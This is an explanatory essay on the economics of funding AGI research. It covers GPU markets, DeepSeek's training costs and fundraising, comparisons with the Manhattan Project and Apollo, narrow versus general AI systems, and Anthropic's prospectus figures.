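Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are chips that do many simple calculations at once.) Waiting works only if somebody else pays for the faster chips, and in 2012 that was mostly people who played video games. No university department could have financed the design of a GPU like the GTX 580. Nvidia designed GPUs to draw three-dimensional scenes. Hsu explains that in 2007 the company released CUDA, a programming system that let researchers use the chips for other calculations, including the matrix multiplications that neural networks need.

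Early deep learning was less cheap than it looked. The two cards may have cost $1,000, but the chip industry had spent billions of dollars to make cards like them possible. Li's pictures came from the web, which companies and ordinary users had filled for their own purposes.

This objection shows that the research needed a large commercial market somewhere, but not that anyone had to expect a profit from AGI, or from AI at all. The objection is stronger for present research, because a frontier laboratory now needs tens of thousands of chips that Nvidia and others designed for data centres, and AI developers and their customers pay for that design work. If AI stopped making money, the games industry would still buy graphics chips, but it would be unlikely to pay for the next generation of AI hardware at today's pace.

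Commercial money also arrived quickly once the idea worked. Google bought DNNresearch, the company Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had set up, within months of the contest. As Nelson and Arrow would roughly have expected, public funding supported neural networks for the 25 years when a return was far away, and private funding took over when it was close.

### Laboratories without a product

Two of today's leading laboratories began with the goal of building AGI and had no product to sell. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Hassabis often said that they would solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. OpenAI announced in 2015 that its work would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", four years before it created a company that investors could put money into.

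DeepMind is weaker evidence than it looks, because venture capitalists paid for its early research. They did not require a product, but they presumably hoped to sell their shares at a profit. Google bought the company in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million, a tiny sum compared with the trillions of dollars that people now mention. OpenAI's donors are a better example because they expected no financial return, but they gave only $137 million.

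### Why researchers do it, and why funders do

Some leading researchers have said that curiosity motivates them. In 2015 Hinton told the New Yorker that he could give the usual arguments for continuing his research, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Liang Wenfeng, the hedge-fund manager who founded DeepSeek, gave curiosity as his main reason in a 2023 interview with the Chinese business publication 36Kr. He compared buying thousands of chips to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people who are eager to play it.

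Fear of a rival shows up in private messages. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The desire for prestige is harder to document, because people rarely admit to it. But academics compete for prestige all the time, and the ImageNet contest gave them a public ranking. Other scientists have cited the AlexNet paper more than 172,000 times. Hinton joked to the museum that his two students had the idea and made it work, and he got the Nobel Prize.

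People can believe in a mission and also want to be rich. In a 2017 private journal entry made public through Musk's lawsuit, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. In November 2026 Bloomberg estimated his fortune at about $25.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). This doesn't prove that he was insincere about the mission, but it is a reason not to take founders' public statements as a full account of their motives.

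More importantly, most of these statements come from people who do or run the research, and someone else usually has to buy the chips. Curiosity can make research cheaper, but only a very rich person could pay for frontier compute out of curiosity. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI would still have had to find more than half of the money for GPT-4 even if every researcher behind it had worked for free.

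Fear of a rival is different because funders feel it too. For a company, it is often a financial motive. Any money Google spends on AI to protect its advertising business is spent for profit, even if AGI never earns anything. Governments can act on this fear without a financial motive, and two states can keep up an arms race for decades without either profiting from it.

### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

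The United States has twice paid for huge technical projects out of fear of a rival, first to build an atomic bomb and then to put astronauts on the moon. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a report for Congress, compares the two with the government's research into new energy sources after the oil crises of the 1970s. The table puts the report's figures next to a 2026 forecast by TS Lombard, an economic research firm. The firm expects the United States to account for more than 80% of $800 billion in worldwide spending on AI and data centres, according to *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026).

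| | Total cost | Length | Share of US GDP at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $22 billion (2008 dollars) | 5 years | 0.4% |
| Apollo | $98 billion (2008 dollars) | 14 years | 0.4% |
| Federal energy research | $118 billion (2008 dollars) | 35 years | 0.1% |
| AI and data centres, United States | About $640 billion (2026 dollars) | 1 year | About 2% |

Private companies are spending about five times as large a share of the country's income on AI as the government spent on the atomic bomb or the moon landings in their most expensive years. In February, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone expected to spend about $650 billion on capital expenditure during the year, compared with $31 billion a decade ago, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026).

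A state might still pay for frontier AI research, which accounts for only part of the 2%. The $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026 is about 0.16% of American GDP, less than half of the Manhattan Project's share, and some of that compute serves customers. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* puts the Manhattan Project's share, 0.4% of GDP, at about $122 billion a year today, enough to pay for OpenAI's compute twice.

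Epoch AI also estimates what could be bought with a budget as large as NASA's at the peak of Apollo, which it puts at 0.8% of GDP, or about $244 billion a year today. Three years of that spending would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly 6,000 times as much as GPT-4 used and about two years ahead of the trend. The 0.8% may be too high, because Stine's figures put NASA's total budget in 1966 at only one and a half times its spending on Apollo, which implies about 0.6%. With a quarter less money, the run would still be more than 4,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

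Money is therefore not the main obstacle to a state project, but the conditions under which states spend it may be. Stine finds that both successful projects answered a threat, had a concrete goal, and made something that the government itself would use. The army estimated early on that the bomb would cost about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the final cost was $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946. Congressional leaders in effect gave officials unlimited funds while knowing almost nothing about the project, whereas an investor who pays in stages would probably have asked more questions.

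Energy research lacked those conditions, and people generally consider it less successful. Its goals sometimes conflicted, and the technologies it produced had to sell. Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to finance large plants that industry considered too risky, but the programme ended in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen. AGI research has some features of each case. A government could see a rival's progress as a threat and would have its own uses for the technology, but people disagree about what would count as achieving AGI.

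Governments would also have to spend more on research than they do now. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, puts all US federal research and development at 0.6% of GDP, down from 2% in the 1960s, so an AI programme on the Manhattan scale would increase that budget by two-thirds. Wars and the space race have produced such increases before. The historical record supports the claim that a state could pay for AGI research without profit, but it provides much less evidence about whether one would do so without a frightening rival.

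### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million bought

Liang started DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded that trades using computer models. High-Flyer had reportedly gathered about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before American export rules cut off sales to China. It paid for DeepSeek's research with its own money, with no outside investors and no pressing need for revenue. Within two years, DeepSeek was close enough to the leading AI companies to set off a trillion-dollar fall in stock markets.

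Investors panicked partly because DeepSeek's technical report on V3, a model it released in December 2024, gave a training cost of $5.576 million. The company had multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek explained in the report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and trial experiments. It also excluded salaries. DeepSeek used 2,048 of its own chips for about two months, which would have cost tens of millions of dollars to buy. DeepSeek reported in the journal Nature that R1, the reasoning model it built on top of V3, added only $294,000.

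A better estimate of V3's cost has to include failed experiments. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs took about 10% to 23% of research compute. If the same was true of V3, DeepSeek spent roughly $25 million to $58 million on computing to develop it. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed this figure, and it also uses the servers for many other jobs. The company certainly spent more than $6 million, but still far less than its American rivals.

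Like AlexNet, DeepSeek benefited from a market outside AI. Trading profits from the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for its chips, and High-Flyer had built up its AI team and hardware to trade shares. Very few people own a hedge fund and want to use it to build AGI, so this source of funding is hard to copy.

### Algorithmic efficiency

DeepSeek's low cost owes a great deal to algorithmic efficiency, which means using less compute to reach the same result. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

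V3 used several such improvements. It has 671 billion internal numbers, or parameters, but uses only about 37 billion of them to process each fragment of text. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but quicker to multiply.

Chips also get cheaper. If the computing needed to match a given model halves every eight months and each dollar buys 49% more computing every year, the cost of matching that model falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year (2^1.5 × 1.49).

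| Time after a $100 million training run | Cost of matching it |
|---|---|
| One year | $24 million |
| Two years | $5.6 million |
| Three years | $1.3 million |

GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million to train and finished training in 2022, a little over two years before V3. The two-year figure in the table is almost exactly what DeepSeek reported. The match is partly luck, since the slow and fast ends of the eight-month estimate would give about $14 million and $1.6 million, but it suggests that V3's cost was roughly on trend. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued the same in January 2025, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

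### Why following costs less than leading

A company that follows the frontier saves more than the table shows. Besides skipping some of the leader's failed experiments, it can learn which methods worked from papers, open models and newly hired staff. It can also train its model on answers from the leader's model, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models.

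A leading laboratory can use better algorithms too. If a new method needs a quarter of the compute, a laboratory that keeps its budget the same gets the equivalent of four times as much. Efficiency lowers the cost of reaching a level that someone has already reached, but not the cost of staying ahead of a competitor with the same methods and more chips.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long a much smaller reward might delay research. If costs fall by a factor of 4.2 a year, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's budget can match the leader's model about 1.6 years later, and one with a hundredth can match it after about 3.2 years. These delays are short, which is fair evidence for the view that a large reward only speeds research up.

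These times are too short for a world without large spenders, because the rate of 4.2 depends on chip companies designing better chips for paying customers and on laboratories running thousands of expensive experiments to find better methods. Without those, the rate would fall. The main disagreement is over how much it would fall, and DeepSeek's example can't settle it, because the company has always worked while others were spending billions.

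### DeepSeek turns to investors

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026, in a round that raised over $7 billion (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Liang reportedly put in about 20 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion), twice as much as the largest outside investor, the internet company Tencent, according to a Chinese news report (每日经济新闻, 2026, *DeepSeek首轮融资完成，传梁文锋砸200亿“一票独大*).

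A second, larger round followed within months. On 6 October Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was close to securing at least 80 billion yuan, about $12 billion, after first seeking 50 billion. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* put the final amount at about 100 billion yuan. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, a Chinese-language report that cites company-registry data, puts it at 105.5 billion, or nearly $16 billion, and gives a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, about $92 billion. Bloomberg's lower estimate of $86 billion comes from using the rounder amount. Company records from November confirm that 31 new partners joined the vehicle that holds the investors' stake, but do not show the price they paid.

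DeepSeek needs the money for computing power, as OpenAI did. It plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's best AI chips, about 80 times as many as it used to train V3. In 2024 a hedge fund could pay for DeepSeek's research as a follower of other laboratories, but it apparently can't pay for this data centre. DeepSeek is still cheap compared with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have each raised more than $100 billion.

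Liang still says his goal is AGI. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that he repeatedly told investors he was committed to it, and *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that he put advancing the technology ahead of making money from it. That is an unusual thing to tell people about to invest billions, which makes it a little more believable. But he had more willing investors than he needed, so he lost nothing by saying it. He still owns 67.4% of DeepSeek, and Bloomberg put his fortune at $55 billion in November, the largest of any AI model company founder.

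Liang's investors have different motives. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that most of the industrial companies wanted to work with DeepSeek on technology and products, while financial funds looked at the price and the expected return. Some also hoped to support Chinese AI, according to 世界新聞網, and state money made up more than a fifth of the round. Most outside investors accepted shares without votes, received little information about the company, and could not negotiate the terms. They may not share Liang's priorities, but like OpenAI's early investors, they were willing to leave control to someone else as long as they had a claim on the proceeds. DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares in 2027, which would let them sell.

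## The case that the profit lies in narrow systems

Many of the industrial companies that invested in DeepSeek wanted help with their own products, and that may not require AGI. Some people argue from cases like this that businesses could spend enormous sums on AI and still give laboratories little reason to build AGI, because most customers want a cheap system that does a known task well enough. On this view, the market may be as large as the wage-bill argument implies, but products other than AGI would serve it.

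### Good enough for a known task

In *The Real Value of AI Isn't General Intelligence*, the venture capitalist Phin Barnes (2024) calls the market for AGI "surprisingly small". A manufacturer doesn't need the software that runs its robot arms to write poetry, and a drug company doesn't need its chemistry model to answer customers. Barnes expects AGI to use more power and respond more slowly than a specialised model, and asks what happens if it needs 100 times as much memory. He thinks that once models are good enough, most of the profit will come from fitting them to particular uses. This view also suits his business, because few of the start-ups that venture capitalists back could afford to train a frontier model.

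How much a buyer will pay for a better model depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a company processes a million invoices a year. A small model gets 98% right and costs $20,000, and a frontier model gets 99% right and costs $200,000. The frontier model makes 10,000 fewer mistakes for an extra $180,000, or $18 per mistake avoided. If a clerk can fix a mistake for $5, the small model is the better purchase. If each mistake costs $50, the frontier model saves nearly three times its extra cost. These figures are invented, but Barnes is in effect betting that most business tasks resemble the $5 case.

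*Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that competent data scientists use the simplest model that works, and that few companies have the money or motive to build large ones. That is true, but engine makers earn money even though most airlines don't build engines. The financial incentive for AGI research similarly depends on whether enough companies will rent a large model.

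The post also points to diminishing returns in scaling laws, but concedes that later gains may earn more than earlier ones. Software markets often reward the best product disproportionately, so the leading search engine might earn 100 times as much as the runner-up.

### Testing, insurance and Drexler's services

Engineers usually test software against a list of things it should do. According to the forum post, that list is much easier to write for a system with a few tasks than for one that should handle anything. General systems are harder to insure for the same reason. The maker of IDx-DR, the eye-screening program, can promise to cover clinics' losses because the program answers one question about one kind of photograph, and the company can measure how often it is wrong. The supplier of a general agent would be promising to cover mistakes in work it had never seen. Insurers charge more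 for risks they can't estimate, or refuse them, and buyers would have to count that in the price of a general system.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) bases an alternative to AGI, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), partly on this advantage. In this model, developers make many task-focused systems that together cover all kinds of work, including the development of new services. No single service needs every skill, so developers have no practical reason to combine them all in one system. They can test each component separately, reuse the reliable ones and have rival systems check one another's results. Drexler concluded that "practical incentives for developing AGI agents appear surprisingly weak."

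Drexler objects to one kind of AGI, a single autonomous agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world. He treats "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) as equivalent to "general" in AGI, so a complete set of these services could do most of the cognitive work that humans do. Investors who want to automate all work could accept his whole argument and buy the services instead of an agent. He also expected someone to build AGI agents anyway unless others prevented it, because many people want to and advanced AI services would make it easier.

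He was less accurate about how developers would reach broad ability. He thought broad systems would come from combining focused components, and doubted that training one undifferentiated system on very different tasks would have a compelling advantage. Single training runs have since produced language models that can translate, write code and give passable legal assistance.

### One model, many tasks

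Developers who make a separate system for every task must pay for each one. AISafety.info's *Why might people build AGI rather than better narrow AIs?* gives this as the main reason to prefer generality. In an invented example, a narrow system costs $20 million to build, while a general model costs $2 billion plus $1 million to adapt to each task. For 100 tasks, the narrow systems are slightly cheaper, at $2 billion against $2.1 billion. For 200 tasks, they cost $4 billion and the general model costs $2.2 billion. The costs are equal at about 105 tasks.

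AISafety.info lists conditions for the argument to hold. Developers need a design that they can scale up without much trouble, and the general model must not lose too much skill at each task or need too much extra compute. The compute condition matters most for tasks that people repeat very often. If a buyer saves $19 million by adapting an existing general model, but each use costs one cent more than with a narrow system, the extra cost cancels the saving after 1.9 billion uses.

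| Uses a year | Extra running cost of the general model over two years | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $200,000 | General model |
| 1 billion | $20 million | Narrow system, just |
| 10 billion | $200 million | Narrow system |

A small specialised model makes sense for a search engine that ranks billions of pages, but not for a law firm that reviews a few thousand leases.

Drexler also stresses shared costs, but he means costs shared among copies of one system. Every car in a self-driving fleet can use what the whole fleet has learned, so the cost per car falls as the fleet grows. That helps a narrow product with many users as much as a general one. A general system can also spread the cost of training over thousands of unrelated tasks, including those with only a few hundred users.

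Training on many tasks can also improve performance on each of them. Contracts, medical letters and computer programs share much of their logic and background knowledge, so a model that has learned from all of them needs fewer examples of each. A contract reviewer that knows nothing about shipping will not notice an absurd clause in a shipping contract. The benefit is smaller for a task such as reading mammograms, because the images are unlike most of a general model's training data.

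### Buyers who want the whole job done

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that customers will prefer systems that act. In his terms, a tool AI gives an answer for a person to use, while an agent AI carries out the task. People who ask for driving directions want to reach their destination, and would rather not drive.

A person who has to approve each step also slows the work down. If human approval causes half the delay in a share-trading system, no improvement to the software can make it more than twice as fast. The delay matters more as the software gets faster. Suppose an AI system needs nine hours for a job and a person needs one hour to check it, a tenth of the total time. If the system cuts its part to nine minutes, checking takes 87% of the time, and removing the person would make the job more than seven times as fast. Gwern gives chess as a case where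 people eventually made the results worse. Strong players with computers once beat computers alone, but from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move, increasingly decided games between such teams.

Trading and chess programs are narrow, so these examples show a demand for autonomy but not whether buyers need generality. The two are connected because most jobs mix different kinds of task. A paralegal reads, drafts, searches records, calls the court and notices when a date looks wrong. An employer who bought a narrow tool for each task would still need someone to move work between the tools and handle whatever they didn't cover. The more of the job an employer wants to automate, the more general the system has to be.

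Gwern adds that agents should become better even at answering questions, because they can choose what to study and when to look something up. An agent can also match any tool by not acting, if it has learned when to hold back. That is a large assumption for a hospital or a bank, which would be removing the person who catches mistakes. Laboratories are still betting on agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of a book about the dangers of AI, says this is because agents make business sense and users want them.

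### What customers choose

If most buyers needed only cheap models, spending should move away from the expensive ones. *State of AI* (2026) covers 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process and suppliers charge for. They passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which customers can use only through the supplier, were both expensive and heavily used. Open models, which anyone can download and run, handled large volumes of cheaper work.

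On average, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. A supplier that cut its price by 10% and gained only that much use would lose more than 9% of its revenue. But this compares different models, and the expensive ones were often better, so it doesn't show what would happen if one supplier changed its price. The comparison does suggest that many developers choose on quality first, which gives laboratories a reason to keep improving their best models.

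Usage also differs from spending. Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had about 88% of the market for companies' access to language models, and that open models' share had fallen from 19% to 11% in a year. All three suppliers also sell smaller, cheaper models, so the 88% is an upper limit on their frontier models' share.

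*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that, on a test of graduate-level science questions, open models gave the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models made the fewest errors. Evidence from 2026 is more favourable to cheap models. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), the open model GLM-5.3-flash matched the strongest closed models on 50 cybersecurity tasks for less than a tenth of the cost, if it had enough steps to finish. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences in score mean little.

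*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compares nine models on cancer-treatment decisions and shows that spending more can bring little improvement. One open model scored 0.322 and cost $2.07 for the whole test, while its successor scored 0.325 and cost $3.73. Four of the open models also made fewer serious errors because they were more cautious, with errors in 4.2% to 7.7% of cases, compared with about 21% for the least cautious closed models.

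The price gap is widest in programming. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. For a programmer who earns $75 an hour, the more expensive model is worth the extra cost if it saves about eight minutes an hour. Many will find that it does, but the paper cites evidence that American firms are moving some work to Chinese models to save money.

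The cheap GLM and DeepSeek models are general systems, and the same models write code and answer medical questions. Barnes seems to be right that many buyers will settle for good enough, but they usually settle for a cheaper general model rather than a narrow one. This still hurts the frontier laboratories, because the money goes to companies that follow them, and the leaders have to recover the cost of the next advance from fewer customers.

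### Specialised models on professional tasks

Direct comparisons between specialised and general models mostly favour the general ones. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), several general frontier models did better than the strongest medical model. In *LexRubric* (2026), a test of open-ended Chinese legal questions, general frontier models beat most of the legal ones. The exception was LegalOne-8B, which scored 65.14% and beat several general models although it has only about 8 billion parameters. Most of the other legal models were older, so the test partly compared new models with old ones, and two came from developers working on other countries' law.

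Studies in medicine conflict on whether specialised systems do better than general ones. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), practising American doctors compared answers to real clinical questions without knowing which system wrote them. They rated OE, a specialised tool, as more accurate, useful, complete and better sourced than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers attributed OE's lead to substantial engineering and customisation. Better instructions might have helped the general models, and the researchers did not conclude that these models can't answer clinical questions. An earlier study had found general systems ahead of specialised ones, including OE.

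Customisation of this kind often builds on a general model. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) tests Doctorina, a medical assistant built around existing language models. The additions can be expensive. The paper cites an evaluation in which clinical agents were only modestly more accurate than the plain models but in some settings used more than ten times as many tokens. If the underlying model belongs to a frontier laboratory, as with Harvey's legal tools, the laboratory earns money from those extra tokens.

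### AGI as a story for raising money

If customers mostly buy ordinary software, laboratories may talk about AGI for other reasons. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that the promise of AGI keeps investment flowing into chips and data centres. The promise is too vague for any result to disprove. The institute also points to the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which reportedly defined AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits. A company with enough successful narrow products could meet that definition.

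Merchant traces the term "artificial general intelligence" through OpenAI's announcements. It became central in the company's charter of April 2018, two months after OpenAI said that it was looking for more funders and that Musk was leaving. It was in the headline when Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. In July 2024, as corporate clients were growing impatient, OpenAI introduced a five-level scale of progress towards AI that can do the work of a whole organisation, and planned to share it with investors. Meanwhile the company sold subscriptions, access for software developers and corporate licences, including 101,000 to the consultancy PwC. The name of the field is a precedent, since John McCarthy said he invented the term "artificial intelligence" when he was trying to get money for a 1956 summer study.

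The timeline is suggestive, but OpenAI raises money so often that many of its announcements will fall near a fundraising round. Merchant doesn't count how often it used the term AGI at other times. The announcement of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023 doesn't fit the pattern well, because by his own account it did not mention AGI. ChatGPT was then the fastest-growing application that analysts could remember. Perhaps OpenAI needed the AGI story only while it had nothing popular to sell. That would fit Merchant's view, but it would also mean that the largest of these investments depended on the story least.

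The private emails of OpenAI's founders from 2017 are evidence against the stronger claim that AGI was never more than marketing. But the founders did think about their audience, and in November 2015 Musk wrote of the value in "having the public root for us to succeed". Merchant accepts that many people at OpenAI believe in the risks of AI, and says the talk of risk works as marketing either way.

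Better evidence would come from how laboratories act when the two aims conflict. The sceptics' case would be stronger if a laboratory responded to investors' demands for savings by cutting long-term research while protecting its products, or if its predicted dates for AGI kept slipping without any change in its plans. It would be weaker if a laboratory gave up sales to keep chips for research with no early use. Merchant's doubts about demand already look much weaker. He compared OpenAI's $3.4 billion of annualized revenue with an estimate that the industry needed $600 billion a year, but Anthropic alone took in almost five times that $3.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Fast-growing sales of ordinary products are consistent with his view that AGI is a story, though they make investors less dependent on that story.

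A false or exaggerated promise can still fund research, because investors act on the profit they expect. The danger is that they suddenly stop believing the promise. The AI Now Institute points to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the American government spent about $1 billion on similar promises and got little of what it had hoped for. It also cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved a great deal since then, but if investors came to share that opinion, the funding that depends on the prospect of AGI could disappear while sales of useful software continued.

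### If the narrow view is right

Even if customers wanted only narrow uses, there would still be a market for general models as long as adapting one general model costs less than building hundreds of separate systems. Laboratories would work on making models cheaper, more reliable and easier to check, and would add a new ability when enough customers would pay for it. But AISafety.info points out that training a system for a demanding narrow task can produce a more general one than its developers intended, if the task requires a broad understanding of the world.

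Commercial support for more general systems would weaken when the next increase in generality opened up too few new uses to cover its cost. Nobody knows whether that would happen before or after AGI. That depends largely on how many employers want to hand over whole jobs to AI, because a collection of narrow tools suits those employers least.

Drexler's idea of AI that develops new services could let narrow systems pay for themselves with much less use. In the earlier example, a narrow system pays for itself over two years if people use it at least 950 million times a year. If a general model could build it for $2 million instead of $20 million, 50 million uses a year would be enough. Many more tasks would then run on small, cheap systems, and a laboratory that now charges for every use of its general model might be paid only once for each system it built.

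## Who pays the independent laboratories

In October 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must release before it sells shares to the American public. It is the fullest public account of how a frontier laboratory earns and spends money. Before then, outsiders had to work out the independent laboratories' finances from leaks and founders' remarks. Auditors check the full-year figures in a prospectus but normally not the part-year figures, which include everything Anthropic has disclosed about 2026. The company is still legally liable if the part-year figures mislead investors.

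OpenAI has not listed its shares, so its figures still come from documents that investors and journalists have passed on. Private investors paid for xAI until early 2026, when it merged with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and stopped being strictly independent.

### Anthropic's revenue and costs

The half-year figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The third-quarter figures come from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investor-research firm Sacra that draws on the amended prospectus of 2 November.

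| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.14 billion | $0.69 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Net loss | About $13 billion | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion |

Businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue. In the year to 30 September, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each and together accounted for 74% of sales. About 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest. In the first nine months of 2026, nearly four-fifths of revenue depended on how much customers used the models and only a fifth came from subscriptions, so sales could fall quickly if customers switched to a cheaper rival. The five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue. Anthropic estimated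 that 5% to 7% of revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules, and it may have to give that money up.

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter. It made a loss in the third partly because it recorded about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching charitable donations. Without those charges, it would have made about $1.4 billion. It also bought $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs more than capacity booked well ahead.

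Bloomberg's early figures for Anthropic's third quarter, $16.8 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, were both too low. Sacra puts the margin, which excludes pay in shares and non-cash donations, at 15%. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a market commentary written before the filing, cites reports that the company expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million. Both turned out higher, with revenue at $11.56 billion.

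Run rates explain other differences. Sacra estimates that Anthropic was selling at a rate of $80 billion a year by the end of October, while four times its third-quarter sales is $68 billion. Both can be right for a growing company. At the end of 2025, Sacra put the run rate at $9 billion, about twice the $4.6 billion Anthropic had booked during the year.

### How much of the money goes to research

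Anthropic uses one pool of chips for all its work and doesn't disclose how it divides them. Tom's Hardware estimated the split by subtraction. Of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, at most $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to free use of Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. By the same method, the share a year earlier was at least 52%.

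Internal use may be a large part of this. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Some of that code supports research and some supports ordinary products, so 66% is a minimum for all these uses combined but not for research alone. Anthropic also says customers want more compute than it can supply, so the research share might fall if it had more chips.

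For every dollar that customers paid in the first half, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving them, another 19 cents on marketing and on fees to cloud companies and other partners that sell Claude, and at least 36 cents on compute for training, research and internal use. Salaries and other costs brought the total to $1.04, leaving an operating loss of 4 cents.

Customers paid for nearly all of Anthropic's research in 2026. The company has raised $141 billion from investors since it began and still had $131 billion in October, thezvi calculated. In the first half of the year, it took in $3.45 billion more cash than it spent, after buying equipment, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The unspent money still matters, because suppliers would be reluctant to reserve chips for ten years for a company without cash reserves.

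### The bills that have not arrived

Reports of how much Anthropic has promised to spend differ by more than $300 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $542 billion to $567 billion, and Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion. Tom's Hardware reaches $782 billion to $807 billion by adding further deals, some of which Anthropic could cancel. The amended prospectus gives a total of $895.4 billion, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* gives $900.9 billion. The totals cover different contracts, and Anthropic kept signing new ones, so the highest figure is probably the most complete.

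Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments covers payments up to 2045. It expects to spend $447.5 billion of that before 2031, or about $105 billion a year, which is one and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised about $105 billion more in November. If it spent all of that on these contracts, it would still need about $50 billion a year from customers to pay for them. Its revenue is already higher than that, but also has to cover staff, marketing and other costs. Anthropic can afford its commitments if sales keep growing, but could be in serious trouble if they fall, because by Tully's count it can't cancel about 70% of the contracts by value.

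### Operating loss and net loss

Convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares, explain most of the gap between an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the same six months. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion to a company worth $100 billion and can swap the loan for 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises to $500 billion, the note is worth $5 billion to the investor. Under accounting rules, the company must record the extra $4 billion as a loss, although it has paid nothing.

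This charge grows as investors value Anthropic more highly. It was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. It was $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026 and $21.9 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic's net loss over those nine months was $104 billion, of which $94.3 billion came from these charges and $1.3 billion from operations.

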